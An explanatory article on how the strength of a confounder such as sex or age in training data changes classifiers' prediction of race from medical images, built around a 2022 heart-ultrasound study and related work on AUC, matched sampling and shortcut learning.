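# How the strength of a confounder in training data changes a classifier's prediction of race, sex or age

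## Confounders, protected attributes and why researchers predict race or sex from images

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into groups. Researchers have built classifiers that predict a patient's race, sex or age from medical images, sometimes with high scores, but it is often unclear what in the images makes this possible. The model may have learned to detect something else that happens to correlate with race, sex or age in the data.

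Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart whether a patient was White. In one version of the experiment, they selected patients so that 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. Men's and women's hearts differ in ways that ultrasound shows, so a model can do well on such data by recognising sex, without learning anything about race. The models' scores for predicting race did rise as the researchers made the two groups' sex ratios more unequal.

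Suppose a dataset has 500 White patients, 80% of them men, and 500 non-White patients, 20% of them men. A classifier that labels every man White and every woman non-White is right about 400 White men and 400 non-White women, or 800 of the 1,000 patients. If half of each group were men, the same rule would be right half the time, no better than chance.

Race is the target, the attribute that researchers train the classifier to predict. Sex is the confounder, a second attribute that is correlated with the target in the data and that a model can detect in the input. Both are protected attributes, as are age, disability and religion, because law or ethics forbids discrimination based on them. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but that the researchers didn't intend the classifier to learn. In the ultrasound case, the shortcut would be any feature that identifies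 a heart as a man's.

"Confounder" also has a stricter meaning in causal analysis, where it is a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends using the word only in this sense. Sex does not cause race, so it would not count as a confounder under this definition. Experiments on protected attributes use the looser sense, which is harmless as long as nobody reads a causal claim into it.

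Researchers train a classifier on one part of their data and test it on another, to see whether the rule it learned works on new cases. Duffy and colleagues split their data by patient, so that videos of the same heart could not appear in both sets. But a random split cannot show whether the rule relies on a misleading pattern that is present in both the training and test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape.

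A test set drawn at random from the same data as the training set has the same imbalances, so researchers can't tell from a high score whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. To find out, they have to deliberately change the make-up of the data.

The word "shortcut" fits predicting race less well than it fits telling stars from moons. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the choice of intended solution depends on the observer, though most people would say a star should be recognised by its shape. Nobody has named the feature of a heart that a model should use to recognise a White patient. Duffy and colleagues note that the usual ultrasound measurements differ little by race, often by less than the measurement error. Calling sex a shortcut to race therefore assumes an intended way to recognise race, which may not exist.

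### AUC and accuracy

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a yes or no. The usual measure of such scores is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every member of the target group is paired with every non-member, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the member has the higher score (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every member scores higher than every non-member.

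Say three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

| | Non-member, 0.6 | Non-member, 0.3 | Non-member, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Member, 0.7 | right | right | right |
| Member, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, and it depends on a threshold, the score above which a case counts as a member. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier gets the member at 0.4 and the non-member at 0.6 wrong, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises accuracy to 5/6 without changing any scores. If all six scores are divided by ten and the threshold stays at 0.5, the AUC is still 0.89 because the order is the same, but accuracy drops to one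 half because the classifier now classifies no cases as members.

Accuracy also depends on how large the groups are. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in the preprint *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography*, list 25,739 White, Black and Asian patients at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, of whom 4,058 were Black. A classifier that answered "not Black" for everybody would be right 84% of the time. Its AUC would be only 0.5, because it would score every pair of a Black and a non-Black patient as a tie, and a tie counts as half. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, varied the predicted group's share of a simulated dataset from one half to one in a hundred, and the AUC of a classifier of given skill stayed the same. The AUC is therefore a sensible choice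 for race, where groups are rarely of equal size.

However, the AUC does not capture some errors. If a model gives uniformly higher scores to one group of patients, it can rank patients equally well within each group but have different error rates at a common threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in models that detect disease in chest X-rays. None of 117 models had a significantly different AUC between race groups at either of two hospitals, but at one of the hospitals 107 of them had different false alarm rates, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays that did not show the finding.

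### Why train a classifier on race or sex

Although hospitals already have a patient's sex on record, researchers train classifiers to predict race or sex from images, partly to find out whether a medical model could use either without anybody noticing. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a tacit belief among radiologists that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan, and that most imaging tasks therefore have nothing to do with race. But earlier studies had found that diagnostic models, given only the X-ray, more often wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy. A model that can recognise race might make such errors by using it, and the team's classifiers recognised race in X-rays with AUCs above 0.9.

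Researchers can run the same probe on a model built for another purpose. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* took models that detect disease, froze the part that turns an image into a list of numerical features, and retrained the rest to predict attributes such as race. A high AUC means the features contain information about race, or "encode" it. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on CheXzero, a chest X-ray model whose developers had given it no explicit labels for sex, age or race. On 480 X-rays, balanced across the three attributes, its features gave an AUC of 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black race. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely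 better than guessing on race.

A model can encode an attribute without its diagnoses depending on it, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish whether they do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this dependence in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used a linear model to subtract the part of the features that an attribute could predict, retrained the disease classifier on the remainder and measured how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Race was predicted with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure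 was harder to predict than either, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018.

The subtraction removes only linear traces. A small neural network could still recover both sex and race from what remained, so it is safer to call them "hardly used" than "not used". But a stronger, nonlinear removal of five of the attributes left them in the same order, with sex and race at the bottom. A high race score therefore shows that race can be predicted, but concern about a particular medical model requires further evidence.

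Researchers also use the probe to learn about the groups. A high score might reflect a difference between the groups or a difference in how somebody collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates associations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. For example, waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of the collection.

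The ultrasound case contains both kinds. Differences between men's and women's hearts are anatomical, while the mix of men and women in each race group depends on who came in for a scan. At Cedars-Sinai, men accounted for 58.5% of the studies of White patients and 54.1% of those of Black patients. A model that used this gap to predict race would be relying on anatomical differences between the sexes, so its race score would not be evidence that the hearts of White and Black people differ.

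*RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ, provides similar evidence. The system found mainly procedural and contextual differences between race groups, rather than anatomical ones. The paper concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, but this evidence is not enough to establish that, because a list of differences between two sets of images does not show which of them a classifier relies on. Testing that requires altering the suspected confounder and retraining the classifier.

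### Race as a label

In nearly all of this work, a race classifier learns to predict an entry in a health record. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from how others see a person and how that person identifies, and they use the race that patients report. They stress that race is not a stand-in for genetic ancestry, and that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Duffy and colleagues also took race and sex from self-reports in the record. They add that racial categories are imprecise and vary over time and between places, and they fear that careless reports of race prediction will send the "dangerous and false message" that race marks distinct biological kinds.

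Race can be predictable from images because people who report the same race on a form may also share neighbourhoods, hospitals, illnesses and access to care, some of which can leave traces in an image. A classifier that predicts race accurately is therefore not evidence that race is a biological category.

### Small groups, linked attributes and wrong labels

People often confuse three problems with training data that have different remedies. The simplest is that the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to learn it well, and adding more may help. Gichoya and colleagues caution that under-representation alone does not explain the racial gaps in diagnostic models.

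Two attributes can be associated in a data set even when the groups are the same size. A data set with 500 White men and 500 non-White women is balanced by race and by sex, but it cannot be used to determine whether a model trained on it has learned to predict race or sex. Adding another thousand patients in the same pattern would not help. A data set with 900 White and 100 non-White patients, with men making up half of each group, has few non-White patients but no association between race and sex.

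The labels can also be wrong. Duffy and colleagues did not check the recorded race or sex against any other source. One patient's records can list different races, so Lotfinia and colleagues gave each patient the race that appeared most often across hospital admissions. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the data sets recorded that group in different ways. Random errors mostly lower a classifier's score towards chance, but systematic errors are worse because they can create an association between the label and the image, for instance if one clinic guesses patients' race and also uses an unusual scanner.

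### When disease is the target

In most research on shortcuts in medical imaging, the model predicts disease, and race, sex or age is the suspected shortcut rather than the target. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, for example, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. How much the models in their study relied on such shortcuts depended on the strength of the confounding in the training data.

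Researchers in that line of work worry about unequal care. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports that the disease models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, which suggested to the study's researchers that the models take demographic shortcuts. The results of Kim and colleagues fit poorly with that explanation, at least for race, because their model with the smallest gap between race groups was tied for the greatest dependence on race.

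Evidence that sex distorts a classifier's diagnosis of effusion does not establish how much sex contributes to a classifier's prediction of race. An effusion is visible fluid, so a classifier that relies on sex to diagnose it is not using a sign that doctors agree on, whereas there is no such agreed sign for race.

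## How training sets with a chosen confounder strength are built

To vary how closely race and sex go together, as Duffy and colleagues did with heart ultrasound, researchers build several training sets and train the same model on each. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make both attributes binary. Duffy and colleagues used White or non-White, male or female and, when age was the confounder, a cut at 65.
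2. Count the patients in each of the four combinations, which gives a two-by-two table.
3. Choose the confounder strength, b. This is the share of one target group that has a given confounder value, when the other group has the share 1 − b. At b = 0.8, men make up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the others.
4. Draw patients at random from the four cells in the proportions that b requires.
5. Train the model, then go back to step 3 with another b. Everything else stays the same: the total number of patients, the share of each target group, the architecture (the layout of the neural network) and training settings such as the number of passes through the data.

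For a set of 1,000 patients, half of them White, the cells look like this:

| b | White men | White women | Non-White men | Non-White women | Correlation of race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 |

The first row is a matched set, in which the confounder has the same distribution in both target groups. In the last row, each racial group contains only one sex, so the labels for race are also perfect labels for sex. Values of b below 0.5 reverse the link, so at b = 0.2 most of the White patients are women.

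With equal groups, the correlation between race and sex is 2b − 1. If White and male are coded as 1, and non-White and female as 0, each variable has a variance of 1/4, because half the patients are White and half are men. White men make up b/2 of the set, compared with 1/4 if race and sex were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, b/2 − 1/4, and dividing it by the variance of 1/4 gives 2b − 1.

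The formula fails when the groups are unequal. With 900 White and 100 non-White patients, b = 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.6. This is one reason to hold the share of each target group fixed.

### The smallest cell limits the size

The preprint by Duffy and colleagues lists these patients at Cedars-Sinai:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11,036 | 8,483 |
| Black or Asian | 3,118 | 3,102 |

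Race and sex are barely correlated in the hospital's data, at about 0.06. Equal groups would have the same correlation at b = 0.53. A training set with b = 0.8 therefore has a correlation about ten times as strong as the hospital's.

At b = 1, a set with equal groups consists of White men and non-White women only. There are 3,102 non-White women, so the set can have at most 6,204 patients. At b = 0.5, non-White women make up only a quarter of the set, so the limit rises to 12,408, and at b = 0.8 it is about 7,750. But if each set were as large as possible, the matched set would be twice the size of the most skewed one, and a difference in score could come from either the size or the skew. Keeping all sets at 6,204 avoids this but leaves out 19,535 of the 25,739 patients, or 76%. The set for b = 0.8 would have 2,482 White men, 620 White women, 620 non-White men and 2,482 non-White women. These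 numbers are only an illustration. Duffy and colleagues kept the size constant, but the make-up of their subsets is in the supplement to the published paper.

Controlling for confounders can shrink a training set, and the smaller size alone can lower a classifier's AUC considerably. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), classifiers predicted sex, age group and race from microscope images of tissue under four training regimes. For breast tissue, the race AUC was 0.750 in the first regime, 0.642 in the controlled one and 0.646 in one marked "RND". If "RND" was a random draw of the same size as the controlled set, as its name suggests, nearly all of the loss under control came from having less data. For bone and joint tissue, the three figures were 0.637, 0.546 and 0.577, so the control seems to have had an effect of its own there.

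### Setting the strength in the test data too

In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta tested how classifiers cope when the link between the target attribute and the confounder changes. They chose one value of b for the training data and another for the test data. They kept the overall shares of each target group and each confounder value (the base rates) the same in both sets, so that only the link between the two attributes could differ.

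Their main task was to predict from a person's tweets whether that person lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They inferred gender from first names, using US census data, and kept 6,000 users split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender. Their b is the share of men who live in New York, whereas the definition above would use the share of New Yorkers who are men. With equal base rates, the two shares are equal.

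The experiments varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the training and test sets and averaged the accuracy over five random draws for each pair of values. Since the correlation is 2b − 1, it ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, and the difference in correlation between training and test data ranged from −1.6 to 1.6. As this difference grew, accuracy in one dataset fell from 85% to 60%. The effect was much weaker in a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative with horror films as the confounder, because only about 18% of the films were horror films.

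Accuracy can fall like this even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier trained at b = 0.9 correctly classifies 88% of users in the two cells that were common in training and 57% of users in the two rare cells. On test data with b = 0.9, its accuracy is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 57%, or 85%. On test data with b = 0.1, its accuracy is 0.1 × 88% + 0.9 × 57%, or 60%. A fixed classifier's accuracy changes linearly with the b of the test data, and the slope is the difference in accuracy between the common and rare cells.

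Landeiro and Culotta's constraints fix the base rates but not the number of users. In the follow-up, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), they note that strongly skewed sets are smaller, and consider this harmless when there are several thousand users. From 100 users spread evenly over the four cells, at most about 71 can be kept at b = 0.3 and about 55 at b = 0.9. The smaller training sets are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, though. One remedy Landeiro and Culotta tried was to discard training users until all four cells were equal. At b = 0.9 this keeps only a fifth of the training set, yet it beat ordinary training by about 20 points when b differed greatly between the training and test data.

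Landeiro and Culotta found that when 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the classifier put some weight on words associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", to predict the city. Adjusting for gender pushed those weights close to zero but left words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" important.

*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) added the task of predicting from tweets whether each of 4,084 users smoked, again with gender as the confounder. F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, peaked at about 0.9 for location and 0.75 for smoking. This time the paper treated the users' gender as unrecorded and estimated it with a second classifier. Correcting for the estimated gender raised F1 for location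 by 10 to 15 points at the largest differences, so the confounder must have lowered the uncorrected classifier's F1 by at least that much.

Medical researchers now use similar designs. Müller and Berens trained models to detect effusions (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, 95% of which showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They used three test sets: an unaltered set with the natural association between effusion and sex, a balanced set with no association, and a reversed set with the opposite of the training association. An ordinary model had an AUC of 0.79 on both the unaltered and balanced sets but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the reversed set, so testing on only the first two would have missed the problem.

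They also varied the strength of the link in training up to 98% and tested each model on the reversed set. Methods for reducing shortcuts already helped with the X-rays at 70 to 85%, but made little difference up to 85% with images of handwritten digits, where the confounder was stroke thickness. So there is no single value of b above which a confounder starts to matter, and a sweep that stops at 0.8 could miss an effect.

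Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) implemented Landeiro and Culotta's sampling in software called *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They express the confounder's strength as the logarithm of a ratio, which for equal groups is b/(1 − b). They trained at a ratio of about 1:4 (b = 0.2) and tested at ratios from 1:10 (b = 0.09) to 10:1 (b = 0.91). In three text datasets where the confounder was the source of the text, accuracy in the worst-served group closely followed a straight line when plotted against the log ratio of the test data (R² = 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). They found similar patterns when sex was the confounder in predicting deaths from hospital notes, and when race was the confounder in detecting hateful comments.

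Because they trained at only one strength, their sweep measures how a given model performs on new data, whereas Duffy and colleagues' sweep measures how the training data change what a model learns. Won et al. (2025) built the breast MRI data in *SpurBreast* to study the effect of training data. They linked a feature such as ethnicity to the presence of a tumour in the training data and in the validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, but not in the test data. A model that relies on ethnicity can therefore score well on the validation data and then do poorly on the test data.

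Researchers who want a matched set can discard cases from the larger cells or draw repeatedly from the smaller ones. Tan and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally. On test data with the reversed link, accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy averaged 0.65 with discarding and 0.64 with repetition, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training. But discarding works poorly when one cell is tiny. In the film review task, where only 5% of positive reviews were of horror films, discarding left Landeiro and Culotta with so little data that accuracy was around ten points lower than with their other methods.

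### Varying a group's share is a different experiment

Many studies of bias vary a group's share of the training set. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice* (2023), Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues did this for models that outline the chambers of the heart in MRI scans. They used five training sets of 176 people each, ranging from 0% to 100% women in steps of 25 percentage points. In every set, half of each sex was Black and half White. A second experiment varied the share of Black people in the same way, with equal numbers of men and women.

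The difference from a sweep of b is easiest to see with the same four numbers:

| Training set of 176 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Correlation of race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% women | 66 | 22 | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| b = 0.75 | 66 | 22 | 22 | 66 | 0.5 |

Sex does not help predict race in the first set, but in the second, guessing race from sex would be right three times out of four.

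The first design tests whether a model works less well for groups with fewer examples in its training data. For race, Lee and colleagues found that it often does, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. With one architecture, the typical overlap for Black people varied by 0.21 across the five training mixes, and with another by only 0.048. These results don't show whether a model can use sex to predict race, because race and sex were unrelated in every training set.

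A high b strengthens the link between race and sex in the training set, but it also makes two of the cells small. A model trained at b = 0.95 therefore has few examples of White women to learn from. Its errors on White women could come from relying on that link, from the shortage of examples, or from both.

### Cut-offs, further confounders and repeated scans

Splitting age into two categories discards most of the information in it. With a cut at 65, a patient of 66 counts the same as one of 90. Suppose half of each race group is over 65, but the older patients average 70 in one group and 80 in the other. The set counts as matched, yet a model that recognises very old hearts can still use age to tell the groups apart. Lee and colleagues avoided a cut-off by pairing each person with someone from the other group within a year of their age. Researchers who predict sex from brain scans have matched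 on head size in a similar way. Setting a continuous confounder to a chosen strength is harder, and Tan and colleagues list the removal of continuous confounders as an open problem.

A binary race target also hides differences between the groups merged to create it. At Cedars-Sinai, men were 48.7% of the Black patients and 52.7% of the Asian patients, according to the preprint by Duffy and colleagues. If researchers merge these two groups and match the merged group to White patients on sex, each group on its own may still be unmatched.

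Changing the strength of one confounder also changes others linked to it. In the MRI data that Lee and colleagues used, men were on average 13.5 cm taller than women. If the same gap holds within each race group, a training set with strength b for sex also has a height gap of (2b − 1) × 13.5 cm between the races, or about 8 cm at b = 0.8. A rising score then shows that sex or something linked to it affects the prediction, but not whether the effect comes from sex itself or from body size.

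Researchers could control several confounders at once, but each binary confounder doubles the number of cells, so two of them and a binary target make eight. Landeiro and Culotta tried this with online reviews, varying the type of business together with its location or the reviewer's gender, and could not build some of the combinations they wanted. Duffy and colleagues list 17 diagnoses and risk factors that differ in frequency between race groups. Treating each as yes-or-no, with two race groups, would make 262,144 cells, about ten times the number of patients in the table above, although some combinations can't occur because the items overlap. Matching on each diagnosis separately is easier but can leave the groups with different combinations of diagnoses.

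Researchers can match only on attributes that were recorded. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove all confounders, measured or unmeasured. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when researchers remove one. A score above chance at b = 0.5 may therefore come partly from other confounders, because the data were matched on only one attribute.

Errors in the recorded confounder make the link weaker than researchers intended. If a random one in ten gender labels is wrong, a set built for b = 0.9 has b = 0.82. This matters more for labels inferred from first names than for those taken from hospital records.

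Repeated scans of one patient can also inflate a model's score if they are spread across the training and test data, because the model can recognise the patient. Duffy and colleagues had 433,469 videos from 30,762 patients, about 14 each, so they split the data by patient to stop a model from recognising individual hearts. Tan and colleagues' software likewise keeps all of a person's samples in the same part of the data.

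Researchers who split the data by patient still have to choose whether b counts patients or imaging studies. In Duffy and colleagues' preprint, men were 48.7% of the Black patients but accounted for 54.1% of the studies of Black patients, because the men had more studies each on average. If researchers drew equal numbers of men and women from each race group and used all their studies, men would account for about 52% of the studies of White patients and 54% of the studies of non-White patients. The gap is small here, but it would be larger in a hospital where one group returns for imaging much more often than another.

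## The 2022 heart-ultrasound experiment on race, sex and age

Other researchers had already reported high scores for predicting race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Duffy and colleagues wanted to see whether a neural network could also predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart and, if so, what it relied on. They first trained networks on the hospitals' unaltered data, then on datasets in which they set the strength of the confounder.

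### The videos and the network

Most of the videos (433,469) came from Cedars-Sinai, where 30,762 patients had 51,640 examinations between 2011 and 2021. They show the heart in four standard views. The most common is the apical four-chamber view, taken from the tip of the heart, with 186,426 videos. Stanford's hospital provided another 99,909 videos from 2000 to 2019, all apical four-chamber views and each from a different patient. The Stanford patients were younger on average than those at Cedars-Sinai (59.9 years, compared with 66.5), and a smaller share were White (56.5%, compared with 68.8%). At both hospitals, between 44% and 45% of patients were women.

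The team split the data by patient, removed everything outside the fan-shaped ultrasound image and reduced each video to 112 by 112 pixels. The network received 16 frames at a time, every second frame of a random 32-frame clip. Each layer of the network, which uses a design called R(2+1)D, first detects patterns within a frame and then detects how those patterns change from frame to frame, so the network can pick up both the shape of a heart and the way it moves.

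### Scores on unadjusted data

The team did no matching in the first round. Each race score below measures how well a model distinguished one group from all other patients, and the age error is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual age.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sex (AUC) | Age error (years) | White (AUC) | Black (AUC) | Asian (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.93 | 7.40 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
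| Stanford | Cedars-Sinai | 0.85 | 9.29 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Cedars-Sinai, four-chamber view | Cedars-Sinai | 0.84 | 9.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Cedars-Sinai, all four views | Cedars-Sinai | 0.93 | 7.78 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Guessing the average age for every patient at Cedars-Sinai would be off by roughly 13 years. The networks' errors were smaller, so they had learned a good deal about age, and they had learned even more about sex. Race was harder to predict in every row of the table, and the network trained on the four-chamber view at Cedars-Sinai barely recognised Asian patients.

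From Stanford to Cedars-Sinai, the network's race prediction generalised less well than its sex prediction for White and Asian patients, but better for Black patients. It kept 81% of its margin above chance for sex. For race, it kept 62% for White patients, 70% for Asian patients and 88% for Black patients. These results only partly support Duffy and colleagues' statement that race prediction did not generalise well from one hospital to the other.

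Another odd result is that the Stanford network scored higher than the Cedars-Sinai network for Black patients at Cedars-Sinai (0.71 versus 0.60), though the two were about equal for sex and age. The Cedars-Sinai network had more training videos (150,913), but they came from fewer than 30,000 people, and another video of the same heart adds less information than a video of a new one. If that explains the gap, the low scores at Cedars-Sinai are partly due to a shortage of patients, and they somewhat understate how easily race can be predicted from heart ultrasound.

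A classifier can rely on a confounder and still score well at a second hospital if both hospitals have the same confounder. In the preprint's tables, Black patients were younger than White patients at both Cedars-Sinai (63.0 years compared with 67.7) and Stanford (56.2 compared with 61.9), so a network that used age to recognise Black patients could do so at either hospital. But age alone can't explain the network's score. If ages roughly follow a bell curve, exact age would distinguish Black from White patients at Cedars-Sinai with an AUC of only about 0.58.

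In Duffy and colleagues' comparison, the parasternal long-axis view, taken from beside the breastbone, was as good as the four-chamber view for predicting sex (0.84) and better for age and race, although the team considered the four-chamber view the best for predicting demographics. For race, the long-axis view scored 0.63 for White patients, 0.62 for Black patients and 0.58 for Asian patients. The subcostal view, taken from below the ribs, was the worst, with 0.55 for each group. Combining the outputs of the four networks with a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that turns several inputs into a probability) raised the score for White patients to 0.71. The team calls this improvement modest, but it more than doubled the four-chamber network's margin above chance.

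### Four sweeps

Duffy and colleagues trained a new network at each value of b in each sweep. They grouped race as White or non-White and split age at 65. Their preprint included only the two sweeps that paired race with sex, and the published article added the two that paired race with age.

| Target | Confounder | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sex | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Race | Age | 0.53 | 0.85 |
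| Sex | Race | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Age | Race | 0.80 | 0.84 |

When sex was the confounder, the network predicted race with an AUC of 0.57 at b = 0.5. The AUC rose with b and approached 0.84 as b approached 1. The AUC for predicting sex was also 0.84, and at b = 1 predicting race is the same task as predicting sex. The high AUCs presumably come from test data with a similar skew, since sex doesn't help predict race when the two are unrelated.

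The sweep with age ended at about 0.85, which again matched the score for predicting the confounder. The published abstract gives a range of 0.53 to 0.85 for both confounders together, and the preprint gives 0.57 to 0.84 for sex, so the 0.53 must belong to age. It is most likely the sweep's starting score, from the set in which equal shares of both race groups were over 65.

Scores changed very little when race was the confounder and sex or age was the target. Scores for predicting sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 however closely race and sex were correlated in training, and scores for predicting age stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The team infers that race adds little or no signal to these tasks, which makes sense if a network can recognise sex and age in a heart ultrasound much more easily than race.

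Researchers found a similar asymmetry in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Using 70,075 12-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, they showed that a network could identify which of the five studies an ECG came from with 93.4% accuracy, so a classifier could use the source as a shortcut. This caused no bias when the target was easy to detect, such as sex, but combining studies could introduce confounding when the target was hard to detect and its frequency differed between studies.

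The sweeps are good evidence about what a network will do with a given training set, because the team changed nothing else. They are weaker evidence about ordinary hospital data, because no hospital has a race group made up entirely of men. At Cedars-Sinai, the natural link between race and sex corresponds to a b of about 0.53, so only the low end of the sweep shows how much sex contributes there.

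### The fall from 0.59 to 0.57

The network trained on the full, unmatched Cedars-Sinai data recognised White patients with an AUC of 0.59. With sex matched, the AUC was 0.57. Duffy and colleagues present the difference as a drop caused by matching. It is their only direct evidence that the small natural imbalance between men and women had helped the network predict race.

Simple arithmetic suggests that sex could not have helped much. A classifier that knew every patient's sex and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.5 plus half the gap between the two groups' shares of men. In the preprint, men account for 58.5% of White patients' recordings and 54.5% of those of Black and Asian patients, so the classifier would score 0.52. (The preprint calls these recordings studies, but it counts 168,252 of them, more than three times the number of examinations, so they are probably videos.)

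The gain is even smaller for a network that already uses other information. Suppose that the matched network's AUC of 0.57 comes from cues unrelated to sex, and that its scores roughly follow a bell curve in each group. Adding every patient's sex as an input would then raise the AUC to about 0.574, or to 0.579 if the gap in the share of men is measured by patient (6.4 points) instead of by recording. Both are below 0.59, and the real network had to infer sex from the video, with an AUC of only 0.84.

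The size of the training set may account for some of the rest. The 0.59 comes from a network trained on all 150,913 four-chamber videos, whereas the sweeps used subsets. Sex prediction scored 0.84 on the full data and 0.81 to 0.83 on the subsets in the reverse sweep, regardless of how strongly sex was linked with race. This drop of 0.01 to 0.03 is about as large as the one the team attributes to matching. A fair comparison would need an unmatched training set of the same size as the matched one, a control that some studies of brain scans include.

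The two networks also differ in how many race categories they chose from. According to the methods section, race prediction on the full data was a choice among several categories, but in the sweeps it was a choice between two. Chance may also contribute to the fall from 0.59 to 0.57. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.59 is 0.58 to 0.60, but the team calculated it by resampling the test data 10,000 times, which does not capture how much the score would vary if they retrained the same network. They also describe sex prediction as "mostly unaffected" by race when it varies by 0.02, the same amount as this fall.

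Age is more likely than sex to be a confounder that matters in this hospital. White patients at Cedars-Sinai were on average about four years older than Black and Asian patients taken together. The same calculation as for sex shows that exact age information would raise a network's score from 0.53, the presumed score with age matched, to about 0.57. That covers most of the gap between 0.53 and 0.59, although the smaller training set could have lowered the age-matched score too.

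### Predicting race from a list of diagnoses

The race groups differed in health as well as in sex and age. Of the 17 diagnoses and risk factors that Duffy and colleagues list, chronic kidney disease had the widest gap, at 25% for White patients, 41% for Black patients and 31% for Asian patients. High blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure were also more common among Black patients, while coronary artery disease was less common (28%, compared with 36% for White patients). These percentages, too, seem to be shares of videos rather than patients, since they imply a total of about 151,000 records. A patient who came back often would then have counted many times.

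The team trained a logistic regression to separate White from non-White patients using these diagnoses and no images. It reached an AUC of 0.62, which they call comparable to the results of the video networks trained at Cedars-Sinai. They point out that many of the illnesses leave signs visible on ultrasound. A network could predict race from those signs alone.

It is unclear whether the 0.62 comes from illness alone. According to the results section, the regression used only the diagnoses, but the methods section also lists age and sex as inputs. Duffy and colleagues' preprint contains the same contradiction. Exact age alone would separate White patients from Black and Asian patients with an AUC of about 0.57. If age was among the inputs, illness contributed less than the results section implies.

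The comparison with the video networks is also less exact than it seems, because two predictors can have the same AUC and be right about different patients. Adding the network's output to the regression would test for overlap. If the combined AUC stayed at 0.62, its output would add nothing to the recorded information. The article reports no such test. The regression also had the advantage of receiving the diagnoses from the record, while a network has to recognise them in a short, blurry clip.

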